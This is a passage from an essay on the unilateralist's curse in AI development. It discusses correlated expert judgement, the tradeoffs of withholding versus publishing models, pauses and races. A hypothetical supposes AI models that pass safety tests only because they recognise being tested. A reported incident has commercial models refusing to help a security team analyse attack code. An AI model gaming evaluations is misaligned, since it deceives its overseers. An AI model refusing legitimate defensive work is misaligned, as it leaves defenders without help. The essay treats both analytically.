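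An honest majority can also be wrong. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, studied groups whose members all judge the same evidence. Adding members makes the majority more likely to read the evidence correctly, but it doesn't correct misleading evidence. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right can only approach the chance that the evidence points to the truth.

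Suppose the shared evidence points the right way 80% of the time, and each researcher reads it correctly 90% of the time. One researcher will be right 74% of the time, a majority of five 79%, and a majority of a thousand only 80%.

A lab with its own evidence has more reason to dissent when the researchers who disagree with it all rely on the same evidence. Suppose good and bad methods are equally common, and a thousand researchers reject a method because of shared evidence that leaves a 20% chance that it is good. The lab then runs an independent experiment, of a kind that is right 75% of the time, and the result favours the method. The chance that the method is good rises to 43%, and a second independent experiment with the same result raises it to 69%. But if just five researchers had rejected the method, each on separate evidence that was right 74% of the time, the chance would be below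 5% even after both experiments.

AI safety researchers often read the same papers, work with the same colleagues and depend on the same few funders. Another commenter on Hornbein's post imagines that 90% of a population take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10% follow many gurus and all disagree with the first. The minority may then have more independent evidence than the majority. The same commenter notes that good forecasters become more confident when people who seldom agree reach the same conclusion.

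If the majority all rely on one source, their agreement counts for less, but that isn't evidence for the opposite view. A lab that wants to go ahead should be able to say which experiment, data or experience it has that the others lack.

### The costs of waiting

Withholding a technology can also do harm, particularly if other people get it anyway. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a lab that has built an AI model useful for both attack and defence. The lab can keep access restricted, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the model, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it with few restrictions.

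Restriction does not keep skilled attackers out for good. They may steal the AI model, train a copy on its outputs or find a similar one elsewhere. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, can find substitutes too. In the mathematical model, each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute in any given period. Restriction then gives skilled attackers more access over time than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster.

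In Commey's main example, attackers need 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute, and defenders need 1.43. After a year of restriction, attackers have a 61% chance of having one and defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing at once would therefore have raised the attackers' chance by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. If attackers instead needed five years on average and defenders eight months, publishing would add 82 points for attackers and only 22 for defenders, so withholding would look much better.

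The condition alone does not determine what the lab should do. Unskilled attackers have few other ways to get the technology, so publication helps them a lot, and the lab cannot recall what it has published. When these factors are included, the best choice in the main example is to give defenders a head start of about 1.7 years and then publish with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Restricted access was best in 18%, a head start in 31%, immediate publication with safeguards in 44%, and publication with few restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. With a wider range, restricted access was best in 32% of cases.

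A head start helps only if defenders use it quickly. If defenders take an average of two years to put protection in place and attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start gives defenders an 11% chance of finishing first. Even an unlimited head start would barely improve that, because attackers would usually find a substitute before defenders finished.

Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. In July 2026, for example, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the material contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an openly available model that it ran itself. Nobody has compared the two kinds of model on the same incident, so it is unclear how much such refusals hinder defenders in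 general.

Commey's model makes the objection precise, but it depends on waiting times that nobody has measured. If several labs guess these times separately, the lab most convinced that restriction hurts defenders will publish first, which recreates the unilateralist's curse.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks that a well-run delay observed by everyone would be worthwhile if each year of it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He compares this reduction with the share of the population that dies each year, about 0.75%, and with an assumed 0.1% yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe. Safe superintelligence might prevent both, so a delay that no longer makes AI safer is harmful.

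A lab that pauses alone achieves less, because its rivals continue. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. A joint pause could restrain more developers, but Carlsmith worries that enforcing one could concentrate power or help authoritarian states catch up. He still wants governments and companies to build the ability to slow down.

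He also questions the assumption that rivals will always race. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing lowers the risk by 10 points if the rival was going to rush, but raises it by 40 if the rival would have waited. A country that cared only about avoiding extinction, and was sure of winning a race, should rush only if it was more than 80% confident that its rival would. If several countries estimate their rivals' intentions separately, the most suspicious one may start the race.

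The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a similar judgement in 1939. He had realised that uranium might make a bomb possible and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. His case shows that even a reasonable fear that a less careful actor will go ahead can be mistaken.

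### Questions to ask before going ahead

An actor who disagrees with the others should consider whether anyone could undo the step, and whether anyone could undo the effects of waiting. The OECD says that both the costs and the benefits of a decision can be irreversible, and that the usual rule for cost-benefit analysis needs adjusting only if there is also a chance to learn more. Waiting six months for a decisive experiment can be well worthwhile, but the same delay is much harder to justify if there is no plan to learn anything from it.

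It also matters who would bear the harm. An actor who risks mainly its own money or reputation can reasonably take chances that would be wrong if the harm fell on strangers. Who bears the harm also matters when an actor stays silent, because users of an AI system with a hidden flaw bear a risk they haven't agreed to.

The more people have considered a step and declined to take it, the stronger an actor's evidence for taking it needs to be. This number doesn't include people who never knew of the option.

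The actor should also find out what the people who disagree know. If it has evidence they haven't seen, it should share as much as it safely can before acting. Their objections count for much more if they still hold them after seeing it.

Other people may have held back out of fear, in which case their restraint is weak evidence that the step is bad. Their restraint is stronger evidence if it cost them money, because they had a reason to act and still declined.

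### Two decisions

Suppose a researcher discovers that models built on a popular paradigm pass safety tests only because they recognise they are being tested. About 20 employees at several labs have seen signs of this, but none has published. Suppose also that a lab has found a training method that makes its favoured paradigm much more capable, and four other labs have kept similar methods private.

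| Question | Publishing the warning | Releasing the method |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly, since others can test the claim and correct it | No |
| Who bears the harm if it is a mistake? | Mainly the developers and the researcher, unless it helps attackers | Everyone, if it speeds up dangerous AI |
| How many others could have acted? | About 20 employees | Four labs |
| What might they know? | That a repair is under way, or that the test was faulty | How the method behaves in larger models |
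| Why might they have held back? | Fear for their jobs | Concern about safety, or a wish to keep a commercial advantage |

The researcher should usually publish. The employees' silence is only weak evidence against publishing, and the public has a strong interest in knowing that the tests are unreliable. The curse still applies, because the first person to publish may be the most easily alarmed. But other researchers can repeat the test, and a false alarm will usually do less harm than a real flaw that nobody reports. A false alarm would be more serious if it drove developers to a less safe paradigm, so the researcher should say how certain the result is and avoid recommending a replacement without separate evidence.

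If the warning could help attackers, the researcher should first give developers a fixed time to repair the flaw. Commey's formula for a head start can be used to estimate how much time they need. If developers need one month on average and attackers would take six months to find the flaw themselves, a three-month delay gives an 83% chance that the repair comes first. A year raises this only to 86%, so developers would have little reason to ask for that long. The researcher can also announce that the flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it.

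The lab with the stronger training method should usually keep it private, because it can't recall the method once it is published and everyone would bear the harm of a mistake. It should ask the other labs why they have not published, and have outsiders with no stake in the paradigm examine its evidence. If the others kept their methods private only to make money, their silence is weak evidence of danger, and the lab might reasonably publish if the safety benefit is large even on a sceptic's estimates. If one of them has found that the method makes larger models harder to control, the lab should not publish.

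If the lab argues that a careless rival will soon release a similar method anyway, it should be able to explain how publishing first would make the rival's release less harmful. For example, developers would adopt a safety feature that the rival's version lacks. If the lab's method also fixes the flaw that the researcher found, the lab can give it first to the developers whose models have the flaw, while the researcher publishes the warning.
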